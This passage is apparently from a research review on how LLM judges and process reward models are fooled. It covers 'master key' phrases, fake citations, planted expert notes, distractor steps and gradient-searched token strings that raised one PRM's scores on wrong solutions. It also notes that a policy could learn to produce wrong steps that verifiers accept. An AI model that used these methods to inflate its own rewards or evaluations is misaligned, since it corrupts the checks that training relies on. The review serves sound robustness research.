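Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's answer. Such a judge would say yes whenever it can solve the problem, whatever the policy wrote. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. But on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. Qwen2.5-72B also accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of problems from AIME, a hard competition,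 and it presumably couldn't solve nearly that many. So the suspected behavior is probably only part of the explanation.

Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting master keys fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Majority voting can't fix an error that a judge makes most of the time. If a judge accepts a master key 60% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts will accept it 68% of the time, whereas voting would reduce a 20% rate to 6%.

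Blocking the known phrases wouldn't be enough either. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to their English phrases and easily found more that fool graders. One of them, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K problems.

Their defence is to train the judge on empty answers. They started with 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled it as a wrong answer. These sentences typically announce what the solution will do, and none of them matched a key from the test. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples. The resulting "Master-RMs" had average false-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.8%.

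Most of the improvement, however, came from the ordinary examples. Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 12.6% before further training. Training on the 160,000 graded answers reduced this to 1.1%, and adding the empty answers reduced it to 0.1%. The empty answers helped more in the worst case, cutting the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. They also didn't make the judge noticeably worse at its normal task. Its agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM.

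These tests cover only short phrases without an answer, so they don't show how a Master-RM handles a complete but wrong solution with persuasive wording. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether phrases near the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, have a similar effect.

### Are newer judges less biased?

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same prompts to two judges from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). Each judge chose the better of two answers. The researchers then swapped the order of the answers or added a cue, such as a fake citation, an emotional tone or a claim that most people prefer one of them.

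Judges sometimes change their verdict even when they get the same prompt twice. Qwen3.8-27B did so on about 9% of the everyday user questions. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract these chance changes:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a repeat

If a cue changes 12% of verdicts and a plain repeat changes 9%, the excess is only 3 points.

The order of the answers strongly affected the judges from 2024, with an excess of 37 and 21 points, but hardly affected those from 2026, whose excess was at most 6. The newer judges still react to emotional tone and fake citations at least as strongly as the older ones. They also penalise padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. All five judges were biased when the better answer was padded.

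Across all the tests, the excess averaged 14.0 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and between 8.6 and 11.3 for the 2026 judges. So they are better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not clearly better than GPT-4o. On questions with a definite answer, the cues lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 99% to 87%, Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 97% to 84% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 94% to 77%.

But both answers to these questions reach the right result, so "accuracy" here means picking the clearer and more coherent one. Padding or an angry tone can make an answer less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may be justified. It may also be reasonable to distrust an answer with a citation that looks invented.

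Lukassen and colleagues mainly study typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The eight they tested were more biased than the 2026 LLM judges. For four of the cues, a typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same. PRMs also return a number, and a policy trained on that score could exploit such shifts even though a test that counts only changed verdicts would miss them.

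Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested more directly whether judges still pick the correct answer when the wrong one sounds more confident. They used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. A language model rewrote the wrong answers in an assertive tone ("It is definitively established that...") and the right ones in a tentative tone. In a separate authority test, invented citations were added to the wrong answers and none to the right ones. The judges had to pick the right answer, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

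| Judge | Confident falsehoods | Fake citations | Fake citations, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Confident wording did little harm, much as confidence markers barely affected the trained PRMs in the previous section. Fake citations did much more. However, Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the original answers, so it is unclear how many of the errors the rewriting caused.

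In the authority test, warning the judge about the cue helped a lot. Having the judge criticise its own first verdict helped less, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 84.4% accuracy with this method. It often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false but still labelled its verdict unbiased.

The gains from the warning may be misleading, because the citation was always in the wrong answer. A judge could get every question right just by rejecting whichever answer has a citation. When Lukassen and colleagues added fake citations, the typical typed decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% if the citation was in the worse answer and fell to 41% if it was in the better one. A fair test of the warning would need citations in right answers too.

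### More lenient, or worse at telling right from wrong?

When a judge gives wrong answers higher scores, it may have become more lenient towards all answers or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hwang and colleagues scored only wrong solutions, so their main experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation that came with the answer. The explanation was a plain justification, the chain of thought that had produced the answer, or an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques. The main test used 180 answers, 96 of them wrong.

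| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Signal detection theory can separate leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong. It assumes that every answer gives the judge some impression of correctness, that right answers make a better impression on average, and that the judge accepts any answer above a certain threshold. Let W be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

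d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ × (z(W) + z(R))

where z turns a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The distance d′ measures how well the judge tells right from wrong, and c is its threshold. A lower c means a more lenient judge.

Without an explanation, the averages in the table give d′ = −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54 and c = −0.46. With a plain justification, they give d′ = −0.53 + 1.15 = 0.62 and c = −0.84. The threshold c drops a lot, while d′ hardly changes. Cai and colleagues calculated both values for each judge and found the same pattern: c fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, depending on the explanation, and d′ showed no clear change. On average, the explanations made the judges more lenient but not worse at telling right from wrong.

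Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, which understates the problem, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. The size of the drop depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If 80% of them were wrong, as can happen when a policy trains on hard problems, the same rejection rates would lower accuracy from 49% to 41%.

Leniency, like inflated PRM scores, does the most harm when the judge applies a fixed pass mark or when some answers come with more plausible explanations than others.

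Persuasive rhetoric made no difference on average. Across the 41 techniques, how persuasive the arguments sounded did not correlate with how much they reduced the rejection of wrong answers. Text that looked like an explanation but contained nothing specific made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. Support that seemed specific to the answer did mislead them. If this also holds for mathematics, tests with stock phrases will underestimate how easily a well-written wrong solution can mislead a judge.

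*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* points out that reasoning is a useful signal when good reasoning goes with right answers, so there can be good reason to let an explanation influence the verdict. But these explanations don't seem to have been useful in this way, because d′, which measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, did not rise clearly.

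Two strong judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, while the eight open models rejected about 20 points fewer. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but the effect varied by model. Among open models, it raised the rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

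A judge with tools can run code or query a database, so it should need to rely less on what it reads. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on five sets of agent tasks, including software repair and database work. Each judge first assessed every task three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then did the same with a note in its prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

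The note led a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts. In one database task, the judge confirmed that all 200 expected rows had arrived, then failed the agent anyway. In 67 to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

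In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues varied the wording of the note. Stating that the work had a specific fault had much more effect than asking the judge to check for it. The effect also grew as the wording became more certain, from "might" to "definitely", and was largest when the note came from a domain expert. So confidence does matter when it accompanies a claim about the verdict itself. Even a remark from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

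The rates may be too high, because the design doesn't subtract changes that would have happened by chance. If a judge gets a task right 70% of the time, the majority of three verdicts is wrong 22% of the time, so a correct first result would often change without any note. Still, the effect of the wording is hard to explain by chance.

Deferring to an expert is not always a mistake, because real reviewers are often right. The notes in this test were false whenever the judge had been right, but when it had been wrong, they led Sonnet 4.6 to correct 30% of its verdicts. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

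A policy normally can't write in the judge's instructions, so the version most relevant to training puts the note in the agent's own work, where the effect was roughly half as large.

### Do a judge's reasons reveal the influence?

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language model judges' explanations disclose what influenced their verdicts. It labelled one answer in each pair as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. These are older judges, but the results suggest that a sensible explanation is weak evidence of an unbiased verdict,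 so developers who rely on reading explanations may miss biased verdicts.

When a judge grades single steps, the wording of its reasons can still be informative. *C2-Faith* looked at how o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, judged deliberately altered steps. The model tended to write phrases such as "does not follow" or "contradicts prior context" when it caught the problem, and "directly follows" or "a valid next step" when it missed it.

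Steps with procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute" were over-represented among the faulty steps that judges missed, while steps with concrete mathematical content, such as fractions and square roots, were over-represented among those they caught. Procedural wording may make a bad step sound legitimate, or such steps may contain less for a judge to check. Distinguishing these explanations would require writing the same faulty step in both styles and comparing the verdicts.

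## Do step-level verifiers notice steps that are plausible but wrong or beside the question?

Suppose the pen problem also mentions that the shop sells notebooks at 5 dollars each. Maya still buys only 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. A careless solution might go like this:

1. 4 × 3 = 12, so the pens cost 12 dollars.
2. 12 + 5 = 17, so the pens and a notebook cost 17 dollars.
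3. 20 − 17 = 3, so the change is 3 dollars.

Step 2 is true, since its arithmetic is right and both prices come from the problem. But Maya didn't buy a notebook, so the step is irrelevant, and it leads to a wrong answer in step 3.

Step 2 should pass a verifier that checks only local validity, meaning whether a step's calculation is right and fits the steps before it. To reject step 2, a verifier has to compare it with the question. Developers use both kinds of check. A prompt in *NeuReasoner* (2026) restricts an LLM judge to local validity and tells it to ignore inefficient or circular steps. The judge does flag invented values, but the 5 dollars are not invented. *SAFE* (2026), which checks answers based on text passages, has its judge decide whether a step is useful and relevant before checking whether it is true. Training labels can also cover relevance, as in *VersaPRM*, whose labelling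 guide counts off-topic steps and circular reasoning as bad.

In tests, open PRMs accept many steps that they should reject. But there is hardly any direct evidence on how they score steps that use a distractor from the problem.

### Distractors in the problem

Most research on distractors measures the model that solves the problem, not the verifier. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen et al., 2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 grade-school math problems, in many variations. Two early OpenAI models solved every variation of at most 18% of the problems they could originally solve. This standard is strict, because a model that fails at random 4% of the time would have only a 20% chance of solving 40 versions of a problem without an error.

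When the models wrote 20 solutions per problem, at least one was right for 99.7% of problems. So a verifier that recognised errors caused by the distractor could have fixed nearly all of the failures.

Newer models still have this weakness. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that the more a distractor resembles the question, the longer reasoning models write and the less accurate they become.

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built problems from graphs in which each node is a quantity and each edge a relation, such as "1 more than". Only some quantities lead to the answer, and the rest are distractors. Because the graph is known, a program can check every step. On five-step problems, raising the number of distractors from 1 to 15 cut the share of fully correct solutions from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1.

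They also trained a PRM to guide a search. The program found the first mistake in each training solution and labelled that step and all later ones as wrong. Defining an irrelevant quantity counted as a mistake, so a PRM trained on these labels should learn to reject steps like the one with the notebook. The policy was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained in five versions with different levels of distraction. On problems longer than those in training, the search raised the share of fully correct solutions by 2.6 to 6.3 points, depending on the version. The best version improved from 18.6% to 24.2%.

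This is weak evidence that the PRM detected distractors. Yang and colleagues don't report the PRM's accuracy on single steps or separate avoided distractors from avoided arithmetic errors. They compare the search with plain generation, so some of the gain may come from trying more candidates. The labels may also be unreliable. In their published example of a faulty solution, the labels turn negative at a quantity needed for the answer, but the actual error comes later, when the solution subtracts the wrong quantity.

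Strong evidence therefore shows that distractors harm solvers, but hardly any studies have measured the harm to verifiers. A direct test would compare the scores a verifier gives to two solutions to the same problem, one that ignores the distractor and one that uses it in correct arithmetic.

### What happens when the question is missing or wrong?

A verifier can only recognise the notebook as irrelevant if it uses the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models use the question by removing it, swapping it for another or changing its numbers. They also deleted parts of the solution. They used Skywork and RLHFlow PRMs, taking the last step's score as the solution's score, and an RLHFlow model that scores whole solutions.

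Removing the question changed the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM relatively little. Replacing the question with another changed them more, and on GSM8K, changing the numbers had the largest effect. Among the deletions, removing everything except the final answer changed the scores most.

The table shows the accuracy of the answers that two of the PRMs selected, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. Different policies wrote the solutions, so the columns aren't comparable.

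| Input to the PRM | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | RLHFlow 8B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Question removed | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the steps removed | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Question swapped | 65.4% | 23.2% |
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |

Both PRMs keep about four fifths of their benefit when the question is removed from their input. Xu and colleagues conclude that PRMs mainly score solutions for coherence, which requires little understanding of the problem.

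If a PRM ignored the question, swapping the question would not change its scores, but the RLHFlow PRM loses its whole benefit when given the wrong question. A good verifier should lose its benefit too, because every solution is wrong for the swapped question and their ranking no longer means much. Changing the numbers in a question also makes a correct solution wrong, so a large change in score is desirable there as well. The Skywork PRM is more worrying because it keeps about half of its benefit with the wrong question, which suggests that it relies more on the solution alone, although its benefit is only 2.1 points to begin with.

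Removing the question may do little harm because solutions usually repeat the information they need. "4 pens at 3 dollars cost 12 dollars" reveals most of the pen problem. A reader without the question could catch an arithmetic slip but not notice that the notebook is irrelevant, since "the pens and a notebook cost 17 dollars" would look normal. The benchmarks contain few distractors like this, so a PRM can do well on them without the question and still need the question to catch distractors.

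The first half of the paper's title is therefore reasonable, if consistency includes consistency with the question. The second half doesn't follow. Xu and colleagues deleted steps but never replaced one with a step that doesn't follow from the others, so they didn't test whether PRMs notice a broken argument. They also report only the size of each change in score, not its direction. (Tiwari and colleagues later tested mismatched questions and invented assumptions too.)

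### Redundant, circular, overconfident and deceptive steps

*PRMBench* tests PRMs directly on wrong steps. It takes correct solutions from PRM800K and uses GPT-4o to insert a particular type of error into each. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked 10% of the problems and found more than 92% of those edits correct and reasonable.

Four of its nine classes are most relevant here. Redundant steps add nothing to the solution, and circular ones return to an earlier point. In the third class, the solution confidently states something false. Deceptive steps look right but contain a subtle change that makes them wrong. The score combines the F1 for right steps with the F1 for wrong steps, and random guessing scores about 50.

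| Verifier | Redundancy | Circularity | Misplaced confidence | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80.2 | 81.7 | 86.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.5 | 63.8 | 71.8 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 65.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 56.4 | 62.8 | 69.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.0 | 55.1 | 78.5 | 69.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM (DeepSeek data) | 46.4 | 48.9 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 44.0 | 50.3 | 47.7 | 48.6 |

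Redundancy is the hardest class for most PRMs, partly because PRMBench counts a redundant step as an error, while many training sets count it as acceptable. A verifier that did well on this class could do worse on invariance, because it might mark down harmless padding.

Confident falsehoods are among the easiest errors for most of these PRMs to catch, which fits the earlier finding that confident wording has little effect on their scores. But PRMBench doesn't include the same falsehoods in a neutral tone, so it can't isolate the effect of confidence. Several PRMs also caught errors more often later in the solution. Confident falsehoods first appear at step 11.4 on average and circular errors at step 4.9, so part of the gap in detection between the two classes may come from position.

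In one published example, a solution includes a step that is true but beside the question. The problem requires the product of two squared sines, but the solution correctly states and applies the formula for the sum of two sines. Math-Shepherd gave the formula 78.5 out of 100, and ReasonEval-7B, another open PRM, gave it 79.1. Three steps later, the solution substitutes wrong values for a sine and a cosine. ReasonEval's score dropped from 68.1 to 49.2 at this step, while Math-Shepherd's rose slightly, from 72.1 to 73.8. So ReasonEval seems to have detected the false calculation but not the irrelevant formula. A high score for the formula may still be fair for a PRM that estimates the chance of success, since this solution ended with the right answer.

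A step can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In an example from *R-PRM* (2025), a solution tests numbers in order but skips 19 and goes straight to 23. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gave the step 0.99. R-PRM, which writes out an analysis before it scores, gave it 0.05. R-PRM's developers chose this single case, but it shows that a step with a missing check can still score high.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) has since reported a PRMBench score 22% higher than that of a PRM trained on labels from sampled continuations. Some medical verifiers reject too many correct steps rather than accept too many wrong ones. On the deception class of *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical PRM caught more than 80% of the wrong steps but accepted only about 41% of the right ones.

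### Why plausible wrong steps get high scores

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* calls high scores for plausible but wrong steps "overcredit". The table shows how often different verifiers accept right steps on PRMBench and how often they accept wrong ones (the false-positive rate).

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM (DeepSeek data) | 95.0% | 87.0% | 8.0 |
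| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 26.0 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 41.1 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 26.2 |

The false-positive rate alone can be misleading. GenPRM accepts far fewer wrong steps than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but it also rejects almost half of the right ones. As a result, the difference between the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps accepted is about the same for both models.

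The 69.3% also includes redundant and circular steps, which may be true. Going by PRMBench's statistics, they make up about 27% of its wrong steps. Even if Qwen2.5-Math-PRM accepted all of them, it must have accepted about 57% of the rest.

This PRM does much better on errors that models made on their own. On ProcessBench, it located between 55% and 71% of the first errors, depending on the problem set, so it can't have accepted more than 45% of them. It still had the best overall result on ProcessBench in a September 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*.

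*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* attributes this partly to unbalanced training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. A PRM that learned only the average step label would score every step 0.73 and, with a threshold of 0.5, accept them all. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is computed for each step separately, so the majority label raises a PRM's scores on steps it is uncertain about.

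Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, point to another possible cause. When labels come from sampled continuations, a wrong step can be labeled good because the continuations correct the error. Balancing the data would not fix this.

The proposed correction, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, one right and one wrong. With r₊ and r₋ for their scores, the loss is

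L = −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right step's score rises above the wrong one's, whatever the level of the two scores.

PRM800K provides about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong next step. For example, in a solution with steps A, B, C and D, the right step after A is B, and C counts as wrong because it comes too early. This increases the number of pairs to about 220,000 without new human labels. Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates clearly and moves on to closer ones.

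PRISM reduced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1%, while training on similar data with the usual loss only reduced it to 67.0%. Each pair in the data contains one right and one wrong step, so this small improvement casts doubt on unbalanced labels as the main cause of the false positives. How the loss compares steps seems to matter more, at least for a PRM that has already had its original training.

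PRISM's training data has two weaknesses. A step that comes early isn't always wrong, because a good writer may skip an obvious intermediate step. PRISM may therefore teach the PRM to penalise concise solutions. It also discards every pair in which the PRM scores the wrong step above the right one, on the grounds that such pairs are too hard to learn from, even though they are the clearest cases of overcredit.

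### The cost in rejected correct steps

With PRISM, the share of right steps that the PRM rejects rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* considers this a good trade, because a false positive can lead a search or a policy astray, while a false negative mostly slows it down. It supports this with a simple model of best-of-N selection, in which the verifier either accepts or rejects each solution and the selection picks one that it accepted. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, α the false-positive rate and β the share of right solutions rejected. With a very large number of samples, the chance of picking a right solution approaches

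p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

If α is zero, this limit is 1 for any β below 1, so false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. But if α is above zero, as it is for every verifier in the table, false negatives also lower the limit. Suppose that 30% of solutions are right and that the PRM's step-level error rates also hold for whole solutions. The limit is then 37% with the original PRM and 44% with PRISM, but it would be 47% if PRISM had not increased the number of false negatives. More samples can't recover that loss. Real PRMs give graded scores, which can do better or worse than this model predicts.

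False negatives matter even more in reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that when a verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the training signal in methods such as GRPO is proportional to the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. A one-point drop in the first share then weakens the signal as much as a one-point rise in the second. If the same holds for steps, PRISM is still an improvement, because it raises the difference from 26.0 to 40.2 points. But overcredit means that verifiers accept plausible wrong steps more often than obviously wrong ones, so their errors don't depend only on correctness. A policy could therefore learn to produce the kind of wrong step that the verifier accepts.

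PRISM reduced the acceptance of correct solutions more on difficult problems. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, it raised the share of errors located from 54.6% to 58.5%, but the share of correct solutions accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6%, and the F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8. On GSM8K, the share of correct solutions accepted fell by only 2.6 points, and the F1 rose slightly, from 81.8 to 82.4.

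PRISM also changes which errors the PRM catches. On PRMBench, the last round of training raised its score for circularity from 55.0 to 66.0 and for redundancy from 49.1 to 53.5. Its score for deception hardly changed (69.1 to 70.1), and its score for misplaced confidence fell from 78.5 to 75.6. Much of the improvement is therefore in noticing steps that are out of place, which the added pairs train it to do, and less in noticing subtle falsehoods.

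PRISM helped when the PRM guided a search or chose among answers, in both mathematics and programming. The results for policy training are mixed. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO scored higher with PRISM than with the original PRM on GSM8K (42.5% versus 31.2%) and MATH-500 (15.8% versus 14.2%), but lower on OlympiadBench (4.0% versus 5.0%). The paper doesn't give the untrained policy's accuracy, so it is unclear whether training with either PRM raised or lowered it.

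## What happens to the same verifiers under fixed edits, token search and training?

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues test open PRMs under increasing pressure, from fixed edits to a search for text that raises the score to reinforcement learning. Rewording a solution hardly changed its score. But a string of 100 tokens tripled the smallest PRM's scores for wrong solutions, and training raised two PRMs' scores above 0.8 while the policy solved almost no problems.

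The tests used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and two sizes of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Only the Qwen PRM went through all three tests. The fixed edits used the larger Skywork PRM and the training used the smaller one, so results from one test may not carry over to another.

Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score as the solution score for Skywork and the lowest step score for Qwen. Liu, Gao and colleagues note that both developers built their 7B models from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, so size and starting model can't explain why the two behave differently.

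### Eight fixed edits

Tiwari and colleagues built PRM-BiasBench by having GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions, or their questions, in eight ways. This gave thousands of pairs of original and edited versions. The table shows the average change in score, where −1 is the largest possible fall.

| Edit | Example | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Compute the sum" becomes "Add the numbers together" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
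| More words | The step explains at length why it divides by 4 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | "Can be expressed as" becomes "is" | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | The result comes first and the reason second | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question swapped | A solution about walking to work follows a question about ropes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers changed | The question now says 8 miles, but the solution still uses 3 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
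| Assumption injected | "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | The PRM receives only the solution | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs do well on the four label-preserving edits at the top. The changes were small for most individual solutions too, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.08. All the averages are slightly negative, so none of these edits inflated scores on average. However, none of them adds a whole step, and adding one inflated almost half of the same Qwen model's scores when the solution score was a mean.

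An unchanged score is good only if the original score was correct. In the published example of added words, both versions wrongly conclude from 8x/4 = 12/4 that x = 3, when the correct value is x = 1.5. A PRM that scored both versions 0.9 would count as perfectly invariant even though it missed the error in both.

The checks on the edits may also make the PRMs look slightly more robust than they are. GPT-4o checked every pair, but people reviewed only those whose score had changed by more than 0.5. Reviewers could therefore remove a bad rewording that caused a large drop, but one that GPT-4o missed stayed in if the score changed less.

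The other four edits had more mixed effects. Changing the numbers in the question lowered Qwen's average score by 0.85. Scores can't exceed 1, so the edited pairs must have averaged 0.15 or less, which means Qwen detected this edit very well. Skywork's average fell by about half as much.

The two PRMs differ most on the injected assumption, and part of that gap may be legitimate. If no later step uses the assumption, the final answer is still right. Skywork estimates the chance of a right answer, so its last score could reasonably stay high. This doesn't justify a high score when the question is replaced with a different one, because the answer is then wrong too.

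Removing the question is also hard to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues group it with the edits that corrupt the logic, but a correct solution remains correct after this edit. The edit only removes information that the PRM needs to check the solution.

### Where the text and the numbers disagree

The paper's text and its table of averages are inconsistent on swapped questions. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with a peak near −0.8, while Qwen's scores stay high. But in the table, Skywork's average fell by 0.20, less than Qwen's 0.32.

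The standard deviations make the conflict sharper. Skywork's is 0.25, so a fall of 0.8 is 2.4 standard deviations below the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie that far to one side of its mean, at most 1 / (1 + 2.4²), or 15%, of the solutions could have lost 0.8 or more, which is too few for reliable detection. The results of Xu and colleagues for the smaller Skywork PRM fit the table better, since swapping the question changed its scores only moderately.

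The text's account of Qwen is better supported. The unedited solutions in the test with changed numbers must have averaged at least 0.85 for their scores to fall by as much as they did. If the test with swapped questions used the same solutions, they still averaged at least 0.53 when paired with unrelated questions.

Surprisingly, an unrelated question did less damage than the correct question with its numbers changed. One possible reason is that "3 miles" in a solution plainly contradicts "8 miles" in the question, whereas a question about ropes contains no walking distance to contradict.

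A figure caption also states that Qwen misses injected assumptions, but its scores changed by an average of −0.78, so at most 22% of the solutions can have kept their full score. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the two PRMs have opposite weaknesses and suggest combining them. But in the table, Qwen's scores fell further than the other PRM's for all three edits that clearly introduce a fault, so the fixed edits give little support to this idea.

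### Searching for tokens that raise the score

Edits written in advance can easily miss a PRM's weak points. Anyone who has the model's weights can look for them directly, by calculating how small changes to the input would move the score and then following the changes that raise it. In general terms, the search tries to

maximise the average of S(q, s + t) over a set of wrong solutions s

where S is the solution score, q the question and t a string of tokens. The string is the same for every solution, so it can't work by fixing their mistakes.

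The calculation runs on the numerical vectors that stand for tokens inside the model, and most vectors don't match any real token. When the search was unrestricted, a single invented vector raised the smaller Skywork PRM's scores substantially. Tiwari and colleagues then added a penalty that gradually forced the search to settle on real tokens.

They ran the search on eight wrong solutions to 2024 AIME problems and tested the resulting strings on eight solutions to 2025 problems. The table gives the average scores on the 2025 solutions.

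| PRM | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

Eight solutions is a tiny sample, but the result for the smaller Skywork PRM is too large to dismiss. For eight scores between 0 and 1 to average 0.924, each must be at least 0.39, so one or two outliers can't have produced it. The changes for the other two PRMs are small and could easily switch sign with another eight solutions.

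The strings that worked on the smaller Skywork PRM were mostly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". A policy is unlikely to write 100 such tokens by accident. The search gives an idea of the worst case, which matters most for open PRMs because their weights are public.

### Did Qwen resist, or did the search fail?

The token search was trying to raise the Qwen PRM's scores on the 2024 solutions, which averaged 0.658 without added tokens. The best averages it found were 0.355 with one token, 0.354 with 50 and 0.437 with 100, which suggests that the search simply didn't work. Tiwari and colleagues instead write that the PRM resists the search entirely. They attribute this to the use of the minimum step score, because raising one step's score pushes others down.

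A working search should do better than that. A one-token search could try every entry in the vocabulary, and it is hard to believe that every entry cuts the average almost in half when rewording whole sentences changes it by 0.01. On the 2025 solutions, one added token did no harm. So either the search got stuck, or the 0.658 isn't comparable with the other figures. Either way, the results don't show that no harmful string exists.

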